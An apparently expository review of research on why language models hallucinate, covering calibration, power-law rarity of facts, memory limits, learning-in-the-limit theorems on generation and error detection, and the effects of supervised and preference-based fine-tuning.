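Researchers disagree about whether losing calibration is bad, though mostly because they use the word "calibration" differently. In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models should not hallucinate "and hence should be poorly calibrated". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the loss of calibration after post-training as damage and want every benchmark to report it.

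In the theorems, calibration is a property of the output distribution, and a calibrated model produces a given piece of text roughly as often as it occurs in the language. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the term for the model's confidence in its answers. For example, 80 per cent of the answers in which it has 80 per cent confidence should be right.

A model that has never read about a person might give each of 365 possible birthdays a probability of 1/365 and therefore reply "I don't know" when asked for the date. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its output is not, because the training text would have given a date. A truthful model has to give up calibrated output where it lacks knowledge, but it can keep calibrated confidence, which it needs to decide when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues call abstaining in line with one's confidence "behavioural calibration".

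In a base model the two can coincide, because the frequency of an answer among the model's responses serves as its confidence in that answer. A developer can also use this frequency to separate them. Suppose the developer takes a base model that is calibrated over meanings, samples 50 responses to each question, and returns the most common answer only if at least 45 agree. Otherwise the system returns "I don't know". Roughly 90 per cent or more of the answers it gives should be right. The system no longer imitates the text, and its accuracy comes from the calibration of the underlying model.

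Calibrated confidence isn't enough to show which answers a model should withhold. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that always reports 70 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated. To be useful for withholding answers, confidence must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A model that always reports 70 per cent has an AUROC of one half.

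A model's confidence can also be measured in different ways, from the probabilities of its words, from explicit statements such as "I am 80% sure", or from its hedging and refusals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly on another. For some post-trained models, stated confidence is better calibrated than word probabilities. Users see only the text, so poorly calibrated probabilities need not mislead them if the wording conveys the right level of confidence. Developers can also train for calibrated confidence directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward that makes agreement among a model's responses track their correctness.

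The GPT-4 histograms measure calibrated confidence by comparing the probability the model gives an option with how often that option is right, on a test that gave the model no way to abstain. Kalai and Vempala presented the worse match after reinforcement learning as a tradeoff for fewer hallucinations, but neither theorem requires a truthful model to lose calibrated confidence.

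## Whether more data or more capacity removes the errors

The singleton theorem links fabrication to facts that the training text states only once, so its lower bound should fall as the text grows and repeats more of them. Kalai and Vempala exempt facts that follow a rule and facts that appear in several places, such as article titles, and suggest that other architectures or learning algorithms could reduce errors about both. Publications are likely to lack this repetition only when they are so new that other sources don't mention them yet. The remaining facts are arbitrary ones that few people write down, and how quickly more text covers them depends on how steeply their frequencies fall from the most common to the rarest.

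### The arithmetic of rare facts

Suppose we rank the facts in some field from the most to the least often stated, and the fact at rank $k$ has a frequency proportional to $k^{-s}$, with $s$ above 1. Word frequencies roughly follow such a power law, known as Zipf's law. A fact with frequency $p$ should come up about $np$ times in $n$ statements, so a text of that length contains most facts with $p$ above $1/n$ and misses most of the others. The cut-off lies at a rank proportional to $n^{1/s}$, and adding up the frequencies beyond it gives

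$$\text{missing mass} \;\propto\; \left(n^{1/s}\right)^{1-s} = n^{-(1-1/s)}$$

Increasing the data tenfold therefore multiplies the missing mass by 0.81 if $s$ is 1.1, and by 0.32 if $s$ is 2. For large $n$, the constant of proportionality is $\tfrac{1}{s}\,\Gamma(1-\tfrac{1}{s})\,\zeta(s)^{-1/s}$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\zeta(s)$ is the sum of $k^{-s}$ over all ranks. This constant gives the absolute levels in the table.

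| $s$ | Cut from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the missing mass | Missing mass after 1 million statements | Missing mass after 1 billion | Distinct facts stated only once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 19% | 2,048 times as much | 32% | 17% | 91% |
| 1.23 | 35% | 41 times as much | 8% | 2% | 81% |
| 2 | 68% | 4 times as much | 0.07% | 0.002% | 50% |

The middle value comes from *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), which estimated it from the frequencies of 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, an open index of research. The exponent varied from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche topics. The middle row is only a rough guide because it is based on frequencies of concepts, not individual facts.

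Coverage removes the errors in the bottom row, where a million statements leave almost nothing out. More data hardly helps in the top row, because a 2,048-fold increase would only halve the missing mass, and a corpus that already includes much of the web can't grow that much.

The last column of the table is easy to confuse with the theorem's singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala remark that in power-law data a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, however large the dataset. That fraction is a share of distinct facts and equals $1/s$. The number of distinct facts, $D$, grows in proportion to $n^{1/s}$, so each further statement adds a new fact with probability $D/(sn)$. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability, called the missing mass, is the number of singletons divided by $n$, so there are about $D/s$ singletons.

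With $s = 2$ and a million statements, the text contains about 1,400 distinct facts, and about half of them, 700, appear only once. The singleton rate is still only about 0.07 per cent, because it is those 700 singletons divided by the million statements.

Developers can also raise the singleton rate unintentionally. Kalai and Vempala note that developers work hard to remove duplicate documents from training corpora. A fact that appeared only in several copies of one document then appears once.

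Das and Srivastava argue that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination, because their bound on how often new statements are false doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. This is compatible with the arithmetic above. Nearly all of a model's new claims about arbitrary facts are false however large the corpus is, but a calibrated model makes fewer such claims as the missing mass shrinks.

### Too little memory for the facts

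A model may also fail to retain a fact that was in its training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest this as the cause of invented references. Guo and Li have a theorem about it, set in a closed world where claims absent from the training data count as false and memory is the only difficulty.

There are $u$ plausible claims, and $n$ of them, chosen at random, are facts. The model stores some information about the facts and later gives any claim a score between 0 and 1. Guo and Li measure memory by the number of bits of information that the stored parameters contain about which claims are facts. Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of scores over facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution over all other claims. They prove that when facts are a tiny share of claims, the least memory that can achieve given error levels is

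$$\frac{\text{memory}}{n} = \min_{\mu_K,\,\mu_N} \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) \ \text{ bits per fact,}$$

where the minimum runs over all pairs of distributions that meet those levels. The result is a rate-distortion theorem, which in information theory means a formula for how much error a given amount of storage must cost.

If the model accepts every fact and a share $q$ of the other claims, the formula gives $\log_2(1/q)$ bits per fact. We can see why by imagining a long numbered list of random rules, each accepting any given claim with probability $q$. A rule accepts all $n$ facts with probability $q^n$, so we expect to try about $(1/q)^n$ rules before finding one that does. The model can store that rule's number in place of the facts, which takes $n\log_2(1/q)$ bits.

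If a model has ten bits of memory for each birthday in its training data, $q$ falls to 1/1,024. For a person who is not in that data, the model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of accepting each of the 365 possible dates. It therefore accepts at least one date for about 30 per cent of such people, and nothing in its memory distinguishes such a date from a real fact.

A model could avoid some of these errors by rejecting some facts. With the same ten bits per fact, a model that rejects a tenth of the facts can reduce false acceptances from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 3,200. If it rejects half of them, the rate can fall to about 1 in 4 million. But the rate can't reach zero when the universe of claims is very large, because the memory needed to accept any positive share of the facts and no false claims grows without limit as that universe grows.

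Log loss does not favour this kind of caution. Guo and Li prove that the best use of limited memory under log loss gives every fact the same high score, gives a share $q$ of false claims that same score, and gives the remaining false claims zero. There are no intermediate scores because if only false claims scored 0.4, for example, the model could lower those scores to zero without using more memory. Any threshold that rejects the high-scoring false claims therefore also rejects every fact.

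Guo and Li tested this on small transformers with between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters, which had to distinguish 15,145 random 15-letter strings (the "facts") from all others. Most non-facts scored near zero, but some scored as high as the facts. The networks needed only about 12 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum for their error levels. When Guo and Li gave more weight to recognising facts, false acceptances rose sharply. They also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or real book identifiers, and it came within 14 to 22 per cent of the minimum. Pretraining sped up learning but did not measurably improve the trade-off.

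These networks learned from strings labelled as false, which pretraining doesn't supply, so the experiments are better evidence about a model already trained to reject falsehoods than about one that has only been pretrained. Such training can move a model along the trade-off, and it may lead the network to use more of its memory for facts, but the limit for a given amount of memory remains.

It is less clear how tight the limit is for a large model. The small transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could store 200 billion facts at ten bits each. Guo and Li expect the real capacity for facts to be far smaller, because regularisation discourages memorising, and because language and reasoning also need those parameters and do more to lower the loss.

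### What larger models recall

Tests on existing models show that both size and repetition matter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Kandpal and colleagues that accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size within one model family. Smith and colleagues fitted a formula that includes both factors.

They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked 8,913 references, and each received a score between 0 and 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

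$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ the number of works on the topic. The formula explains 60 per cent of the variation. It implies that a model with 70 billion parameters scores one half on a topic with about 220,000 works, whereas a model with 405 billion does so on a topic with about 800.

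The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, mostly filled in a template. Only 22 of its 215 references were verifiable, and eight of its nine political science references were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Larger models made fewer such errors and recalled less-cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

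Performance on the rarest topics improves only slowly with model size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the dropout score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, and either figure is a long extrapolation from models of at most 405 billion parameters.

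The study overstates how often a model would need to fabricate. Its prompt required ten references and allowed no comment, so a model that could recall only three could not stop there without breaking the instructions. The number of works on a topic is also only a proxy for how often the topic appears in training text, and the evidence is correlational. Smith co-founded the checking service, but his four co-authors validated it without using his ratings. In 301 human ratings, the service never passed a fabricated reference as real, and its only mistakes were failures to confirm real papers.

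With those reservations, the results support Kalai and Vempala's guess about capacity. Models have no statistical need to hallucinate references, yet small models do so constantly and larger ones less often.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that storage is no longer the main obstacle in the strongest models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model "encodes" a fact if it can supply the fact when given the passage that leads up to it. It "knows" the fact if it can also answer questions about it without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk).

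Larger models stored more facts. In Google's Gemma3 family, the share of facts that a model neither encoded nor knew fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34 per cent. Gemini-3-Pro encoded facts from popular and obscure pages at similar rates (99.5 and 94.5 per cent), but it recalled the encoded facts much more often when they came from popular pages (84.6 against 63.3 per cent).

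Part of the difference comes from the definitions. A model encodes a fact if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but knows it only if it succeeds at all four questions. A model that passed each test for a random 90 per cent of facts would count as encoding 99 per cent and knowing 66 per cent, even if it had no real trouble with recall. Better evidence that models encode some facts they fail to recall comes from letting them reason before answering. In models built to do so, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20 per cent of the facts that they did not encode.

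This weakens the case for a strict capacity limit on facts that Wikipedia covers. It doesn't apply to facts that appear once in the whole corpus, since even an obscure Wikipedia page is a prominent source by comparison. The errors still matter, because models rarely declined to answer in these tests, so a fact that a model stored but couldn't retrieve usually led to a wrong answer.

### Errors on infinitely many inputs

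The diagonal argument of Xu and colleagues applies however much data or memory a model has, because it constructs a ground truth that the model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. They accept that more parameters let a model capture more complicated functions and that more data rules out wrong candidates. Neither helps if no model of the same kind can compute the ground truth. For example, existing models answer in polynomial time, and adding layers doesn't change that. Listing every string of length $n$ in a two-letter alphabet requires writing $2^n$ strings, so any polynomial-time model fails once $n$ is large enough.

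Xu and colleagues stop counting "I don't know" as an error when they discuss practice. A model can then decline any number of questions, and if it declines them all, it never hallucinates. But if it answers a question outside its training data, some possible ground truth makes that answer wrong, as is true of any answer a person might give.

Suzuki, He and colleagues prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still have a probability of error close to zero. Suppose the $i$-th question on an endless list comes up with probability $2^{-i}$. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but these make up less than one in a million of the questions users ask. The theorem covers every ground truth and every fixed distribution of questions. For any error rate above zero,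 a suitable algorithm gets below it with high probability, given enough correct training examples.

The algorithm in their proof memorises every question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty string for anything else. It can fail only on questions it hasn't seen, so its error rate is at most the missing mass of questions. For any fixed distribution, this mass falls to zero as data accumulate, but the fall can be as slow as the top row of the table above shows. They also give a guarantee that holds across distributions, provided there is a limit on how often long questions occur, but it requires exponentially more data as questions get longer. If nearly all questions have at most 20 characters from an alphabet of 27, it requires more than $10^{30}$ examples.

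Suzuki and colleagues say the method is impractical. They use it only to show that the diagonal argument can't explain the errors people see, and it succeeds. They also set aside Kalai and Vempala's theorem as a result about training data that differ from the real world. That is a misreading, since the theorem assumes the training text comes from the same distribution used to judge the model. The two results agree, because Suzuki and colleagues describe what happens with unlimited data, and the theorem gives the minimum error for a calibrated model when data are limited.

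Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts that the reply holds in what he calls a closed world, where future questions resemble the training data. (Guo and Li use the phrase differently.) He also adds his own objection to the diagonal argument. Real inputs have limited length, so there are finitely many, and a training set could in principle contain them all. The $10^{30}$ examples show that this possibility has little practical value.

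He argues that hallucination becomes inevitable again in an open world, where tasks are not fixed in advance and past patterns may stop holding. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which has been fed every morning and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered. A system could avoid such errors by answering only what it has memorised, but then it would answer "I don't know" when asked for $1 \times 2$, even after being told that $x \times 2 = x + x$ and that $1 + 1 = 2$. A second model that checks the first has the same difficulty with unfamiliar cases.

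Bowen Xu's argument shows that nobody can guarantee correct generalisation, but not how often generalisation fails. In practice, it challenges the assumption, used by Suzuki and colleagues and in the singleton theorem, that questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Questions about a user's own relatives, or about last week, fall outside that distribution, and more of the same text won't correct this.

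### What retrieval adds

A system with retrieval searches a collection of documents when it receives a question and passes what it finds to the model. How this changes the problem depends on what the collection contains.

A retrieval database that contains only the training text supplies no new facts, but it does make up for limited memory and poor recall. Kalai and Vempala give this as a reason to consult such a database. Guo and Li likewise observe that their memory limit no longer applies to a model with external storage. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval over further scaling for the least-covered topics. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on unpopular facts that models failed to recall from their parameters.

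A collection with documents from outside the training text also reduces the missing mass. It can include this morning's news or a company's private records, and so cover some of the questions that fall outside the training distribution in Bowen Xu's open world. Xu and colleagues note that their theorem for a single model doesn't apply to a system that uses such a collection, because the system gets information about the ground truth from outside its training examples. They leave open how well the approach scales.

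However, a search index is also a finite sample. An index with ten times as many statements of the same kind as the training text reduces the missing mass by the same 19 to 68 per cent as ten times the training data would. It has no entry for a birthday that nobody has written down, and it may return a page that is wrong or about someone else with the same name. A model can also misreport the right document. Kalai and Vempala cite studies in which models added facts to summaries despite instructions to use only the source.

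Retrieval also doesn't determine what the model does when the search finds nothing. For example, a base model completing a sentence about a birthday will still write a date.

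## Why examples of errors are argued to be needed

A larger corpus or a search index gives a model more correct statements, but no false ones. In 1967, E. Mark Gold began the study of what a learner can do with correct examples alone, starting with learners that try to work out a language from its sentences. Since 2024, several papers have applied this work to hallucination. According to these papers, a generator can learn to stop making errors from correct examples alone, but it usually can't do so and still cover everything valid.

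### Generation in the limit

In this theory, a language is an infinite set of strings. For hallucination, we can think of the strings as statements and the language as the set of valid ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and a generator, who both know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages $L_1, L_2, L_3, \dots$. The adversary secretly picks one as the true language $K$ and lists its strings one at a time, in any order, eventually listing every one. After each string, the generator outputs a string that should belong to $K$ and not be on the adversary's list so far. Nobody tells the generator whether it was right. The generator succeeds, or "generates in the limit," if it makes only finitely many mistakes, whichever language the adversary picks and whatever order it uses.

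Gold studied a harder task, identification in the limit, in which a learner must eventually settle on the right language. Gold proved this impossible even for some simple collections of languages. In 1980 Dana Angluin determined exactly which collections allow it, and few interesting ones do. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation in the limit is possible for every countable collection, meaning any collection whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

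In an example from *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer $i$, the set $L_i = \{i, i+1, i+2, \dots\}$. If the adversary has listed 5, 9 and 2, the generator can safely output 10 without working out where $K$ begins, because every candidate that contains 9 also contains 10.

Most collections have no such shortcut. An obvious strategy is to generate from the first candidate that fits the strings listed so far and move on when the adversary lists a string outside it, but this can produce errors forever. Suppose $K$ is $L_0$, the numbers from 0 upwards, and the first candidate is the set of all integers. No number in $K$ lies outside that set, so the generator never moves on and may keep outputting errors such as −7.

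Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this trap with what they call critical languages. A candidate is critical if it fits the strings listed so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits. After $t$ strings, the generator looks at the first $t$ candidates and outputs a string from the last critical one. This works for two reasons:

1. Only finitely many candidates come before $K$. Those that lack some string of $K$ drop out when the adversary lists that string. The remaining ones all contain $K$, so $K$ becomes critical and stays critical.
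2. Any critical candidate after $K$ lies inside $K$, by definition. The last critical candidate is therefore eventually $K$ or a subset of it, and everything in it is valid.

The generator never identifies $K$, and the subsets it uses may keep shrinking. Similarly, if $K$ is the set of all integers, the shortcut of always naming a number above the largest one listed will miss most of the negative numbers. The game also doesn't require informative output, so a generator could succeed by abstaining forever if every candidate contained infinitely many sentences such as "I don't know X's birthday".

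### The trade-off between errors and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a generator could avoid errors without narrowing its output. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied this question for generators trained on random samples of $K$ instead of an adversary's list. They call a generator consistent if it gives probability only to unseen strings of $K$, and say it has breadth if it gives some probability to every such string. A lack of breadth makes the forward KL divergence infinite, while errors make the reverse KL divergence infinite.

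They prove that if a collection doesn't allow identification in the limit, no model that writes one token at a time can reliably achieve both consistency and breadth, however large the sample. Consistency alone is possible for every countable collection, and the probability of failure falls exponentially as the sample grows. Their later paper on characterizations extends the impossibility to all generators. In the game with an adversary, a generator can achieve both consistency and breadth if and only if the collection allows identification.

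An example with the integers shows why. Suppose a generator can achieve both, and the adversary starts listing 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if $K$ were $L_0$. At some point the generator must give probability to exactly the unseen numbers from 0 upwards, and therefore none to −1. The adversary then lists −1 and continues upwards, as if $K$ were $L_{-1}$, until the generator excludes −2. It then lists −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so $K$ is the set of all integers, yet the generator has excluded a valid number infinitely often. If the generator instead kept giving probability to the next negative number, the adversary would stop listing negative numbers, and the error would be permanent.

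Relaxing breadth so that the generator may leave out finitely many valid strings helps only for some collections. It doesn't help with the integers, because $L_0$ lacks infinitely many of them. It does help if the candidates are the set of all positive integers and, for each $i$, that set without $i$. After $t$ strings, the generator can give probability to all unseen numbers above $t$. Once $t$ reaches any missing number, the generator makes no errors, and it always leaves out only finitely many valid numbers. But its set of outputs keeps changing as $t$ grows. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if a generator must eventually settle on a fixed set of outputs, even this relaxed breadth requires a collection that allows identification.

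### What a labelled error adds

The problem arises when one candidate language contains another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two languages, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. If the true language is the smaller one, every correct example fits both, so no number of correct examples can rule out the larger one. With only these two candidates, a learner can still succeed in the limit by assuming the smaller language until a string of odd length appears, although it can't know when it has settled on the right answer.

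This cautious strategy fails for the integers because there are infinitely many candidates. The smallest candidate that fits always begins at the lowest number listed so far, so if $K$ is the set of all integers, the learner keeps lowering its starting point and never guesses $K$.

A labelled error removes the ambiguity. One odd-length string labelled "invalid" rules out the larger of the two languages. Among the integers, if 0 is valid and −1 is invalid, $L_0$ is the only candidate left.

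Invented references are a more realistic case. Suppose one candidate language contains references to every existing paper, and a larger one also contains a reference to a plausible paper that nobody wrote. True text cites real papers but rarely mentions that a particular paper does not exist, so a learner that sees only true text has no reason to reject the larger language. Someone who marks the invented reference as an error gives the learner that reason.

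Gold had already proved that every countable collection can be identified when the learner also sees labelled errors, and Kalavasis and colleagues apply this result to generation. In this version of the game, the adversary lists every possible string, valid or not, with a correct label. The learner can now succeed with the obvious strategy that failed before, which is to use the first candidate that agrees with all the examples so far. Every wrong candidate either leaves out a string in $K$ or includes one outside it, so some label eventually rules it out. Since only finitely many candidates come before $K$, the learner reaches $K$, stays there, and can then generate from all of it without errors. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical evidence for the value of human feedback in post-training.

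### Detecting errors

A developer might instead build a detector to catch the generator's errors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is no easier. The detector reads correct statements from $K$ and can check whether the model is able to produce any given string. It must eventually decide correctly whether the model can produce anything outside $K$. The paper proves that such a detector exists exactly when the collection allows identification.

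The proof turns a method for either task into a method for the other. A learner that has identified $K$ can search all possible strings for one that the model can produce but $K$ doesn't contain. Conversely, a learner with a detector can identify $K$ by running the detector on each candidate language as if it were a model's output. The detector eventually flags every candidate that contains something outside $K$, and the correct examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks part of $K$, so the first candidate that remains is $K$.

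Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a collection of the sets of multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. If $K$ is the even numbers, a model that outputs multiples of 4 makes no errors, but one that outputs multiples of 3 does. They state that no detector exists for this collection, which appears to be a slip. The smallest number in the adversary's list eventually identifies $K$ (2 for the even numbers), so their theorem implies that a detector exists.

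The set of all integers and its subsets $L_i$ are a better example. Take a model that can output any integer. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector reports an error, then lists −1 and continues until the detector reports another error, and so on. If the detector keeps reporting errors, $K$ is the set of all integers, so the model has made no errors and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms. If the detector stops reporting errors at some stage, the adversary lists no more negative numbers, and the detector is wrong from then on.

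With labelled errors, a simple method makes detection possible for every countable collection. The detector reports an error once the list includes a string labelled "invalid" that the model can produce. If the model can make an error, the list eventually reaches it. But this detector doesn't generalise to statements that nobody has labelled. Gold's strategy can classify new statements once it has settled on $K$, though there is no general limit on how many labels that takes.

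### A fixed rate of errors

All these results require errors to stop completely at some point, but real models never stop making them. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows errors to continue forever, as long as they make up at most a share $\beta$ of the outputs in the long run. This changes nothing for countable collections, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator already makes only finitely many errors. The new results therefore concern uncountable collections, which contain too many languages to fit on any list.

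Panigrahi and colleagues prove that these collections form a strict hierarchy. For every $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection for which some generator can keep its error rate at or below $\beta$, but none can guarantee a lower rate.

The construction for $\beta = 0.3$ can use a tree in which every language follows one path from the root and takes ten strings from each node on the path. Eight of the ten are shared by all languages that pass through the node, and the other two can be any two from a pool of 20. The adversary lists the eight shared strings first. After each of the first seven, the generator can safely output a shared string that the adversary hasn't listed yet. After the eighth, and after each of the other two, it has to guess, and the adversary can always choose the rest of $K$ so that the guess is wrong. The generator therefore makes three errors in every ten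 steps.

These guesses are like guesses about unknown birthdays, because the earlier strings don't help with them. In the most extreme case, the collection contains every infinite set of positive integers. The adversary can then always list a number larger than any either side has named, and the generator never produces a valid string.

Panigrahi and colleagues also report a result by Kleinberg and Wei that makes the trade-off between errors and breadth look less severe. For every countable collection, a generator that sees only correct examples can output at least half of $K$ over the whole game while making only finitely many errors. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary may list the other half before the generator outputs it.

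This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the two measure breadth differently. Kleinberg and Wei count everything the generator outputs in an endless game in which new correct strings keep arriving. With the integers, for example, all the numbers between the smallest and largest listed are safe, and this range grows as the game goes on. Kalavasis and colleagues require the generator to cover all of $K$ at a single point in training, which is closer to how developers train a model once and then release it. Still, Kleinberg and Wei show that a generator without negative examples can cover more than a tiny part of the language.

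Tolerating errors doesn't always increase breadth, either. Panigrahi and colleagues construct an uncountable collection for which a generator can stop making errors but can cover only a vanishing share of $K$. For this collection, no generator can guarantee a larger share at any error rate.

### From the theorems to training

Under the impossibility theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues, a generator fails if it gives any probability to an invalid string, as ordinary language models do unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely words. The theorem therefore supports only the claim that errors have a probability above zero. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge this difference from Kalai and Vempala's bound, which gives an error rate but needs stronger assumptions.

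The theorem also describes the worst case, which doesn't include some familiar hallucinations. Suppose each candidate language gives every person exactly one birthday. Any two candidates then disagree about someone's birthday, so each contains a sentence the other lacks, and neither lies inside the other. As long as the candidates can be listed, a learner can identify $K$ from correct examples alone by choosing the first candidate on the list that is consistent with the examples so far. Each correct date in effect marks the other 364 as wrong. Fabricated birthdays therefore result from finite data, as the singleton theorem describes, rather than from a lack of negative examples. The argument about nested languages applies much better to invented references.

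Labelled errors are a slow way to learn birthdays. Learning that 3 July is wrong for one person leaves 364 possible dates, whereas one correct statement gives the date. The positive theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming that every string eventually receives a label. Karbasi and colleagues say it is an open question how many negative examples are needed. Hanneke and colleagues gave such numbers for the validity queries they studied in 2018, since their oracle judges only what the model produces.

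These theorems concern the information a learner receives, not the training objective, and ordinary text can contain negative information. If the training text included a true denial of each invalid statement, such as "there is no paper with this title", the candidate languages would no longer lie inside one another, and correct text would be enough. Real text includes some denials, for example in corrections and fact-checks, but it can't cover every reference a model might invent. Judgements of the model's own output are useful because they identify the errors it actually makes. A developer could add such judgements to the text as true sentences and continue with likelihood training.

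Preferences between answers carry less information than labels that mark each answer valid or invalid. If a person prefers one proposed birthday to another, both may be wrong. Even if a person ranks ten answers and always puts valid ones above invalid ones, the number of valid answers could be anything from zero to ten. Comparing an answer with "I don't know" would give the same information as a label if people always ranked "I don't know" below right answers and above wrong ones. But that depends on what people reward and whether they can tell which answers are right, and the theorems include no assumptions about either.

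Karbasi and colleagues present their result as support for RLHF, but the labels in their proof can come from any source, as long as they are all correct. A compiler can label code that breaks the rules of a programming language, and a catalogue of publications can label many references. One of the two works they cite as practical examples is about AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, which relies on a proof-checking program rather than people's preferences. The theorems therefore support the use of negative information in general but give human preferences no special role. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection remains possible when some labels are wrong, which is hard to avoid when people judge claims they can't check.

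## How preference-based fine-tuning changes answers under uncertainty

People who write example answers for a model don't know what the model knows. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this as a practical reason to judge a model's own answers in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, announced as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He held that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to guess, and that a reward can teach it when not to guess.

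### Copying an answer the model doesn't know

The technology news site The Decoder reports that Schulman compared a pretrained network to a graph of stored facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. Suppose a fine-tuning example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives "sci-fi". If the network has stored that fact, the example teaches it to output what it has stored. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the network hasn't stored the answer, *Solo*, the example trains it to make up a title, even though the answer in the example is correct.

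People who write example answers can't avoid this, because they can't see what the network has stored. The same problem arises when a stronger model writes the examples. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions and also to hallucinate more. Example answers can show a model how to express uncertainty or reject a false premise, but they don't teach it when to do so. His remedy was to combine them with reinforcement learning, which can teach this because the reward depends on whether the model's own answer was right.

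Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument and limits it to questions that the model must answer from memory, which excludes stories and summaries, where the facts are in the prompt. If a training example contains an answer the model doesn't know, Goldberg argues, the model can memorise that example, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions, or it can generalise and learn to invent answers. When the model is trained with a reward, an invented answer is sometimes rewarded, but inventing answers scores badly over many questions.

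Goldberg calls this a proof that supervised training isn't enough, but it depends on the premise that developers can't find out what a model knows. His conclusion also covers more than human preferences, since he counts any method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning. Some readers of his post objected that fine-tuning usually changes all of a network's weights, so training on the Han Solo example may teach the model the missing fact.

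### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the title's question on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, using short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?". They first gave the model each question ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples, and recorded its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong, and as "highly known" if the most probable answer was right all ten times. 36 per cent of the questions were unknown and 24 per cent were highly known.

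They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Stopping after five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, left most of the unknown facts unlearned, and they did little harm. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the training data, and its accuracy on the test was lower the more unknown facts the data contained. A linear formula describes the relation:

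$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the data set, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. The formula accounts for 86 per cent of the variation. When every training example was unknown, test accuracy fell from 37.5 per cent at the early stopping point to 25.8 per cent after 50 passes, and accuracy on the highly known facts fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent.

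The readers were therefore right that fine-tuning can add facts, though slowly. But the experiment doesn't quite test Schulman's claim, because the model had to answer every question and so couldn't become more likely to guess. Instead, it became less accurate on facts it had previously been able to recall. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that it had learned to give answers without grounding them in its knowledge, which would explain why accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the fine-tuning data.

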